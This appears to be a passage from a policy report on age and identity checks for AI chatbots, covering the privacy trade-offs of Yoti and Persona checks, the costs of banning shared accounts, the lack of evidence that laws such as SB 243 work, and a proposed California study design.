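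Anthropic's age check preserves more privacy than its identity check. Yoti, which checks age, deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has finished, and Anthropic receives only a pass or fail. Persona, which checks identity, keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance to review an appeal.

A provider could repeat an age check during a conversation without storing any data, because it needs to know only whether the face looks adult. To confirm that the same approved security researcher is still present, it would need a stored photograph or face template for comparison. Repeat checks are therefore harder to justify on privacy grounds for trusted access than for teen settings, although trusted-access users are a much smaller group and have agreed to more scrutiny.

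Blocking shared accounts would also do harm, mainly to people with little money. Most people who split a subscription could switch to free accounts, losing only the better models and higher limits. A family with one phone could lose more if the provider blocked or restricted any device that several people used. The Indian and Korean research on sharing does not show how many people would lose access under a stricter rule.

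Cheap family plans that give each person a separate account would reduce this conflict more than any identity check. Providers would lose some revenue, which may be one reason bans on sharing are more common than such plans.

No published study shows that any of these contracts or laws has reduced leakage on AI chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released figures on sharing before and after a change in their terms. SB 243 has been in force for 11 months and Australia's codes for nine. The closest measurement of borrowing comes from Australia's separate limit on social media accounts. eSafety's figure for children who have used adult AI services is a poor baseline because it includes anyone who has ever used one. A 15-year-old who tried one in 2025 would still be included in 2027, even if the codes had worked perfectly since.

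California is a better place to study this, because AB 1043 starts on a fixed date and many other states have no device signal. Researchers could ask children in California and in comparable states whose device and whose account they last used for a chatbot, then ask the same children again a year later. The first survey would have to happen before the signals begin in January.
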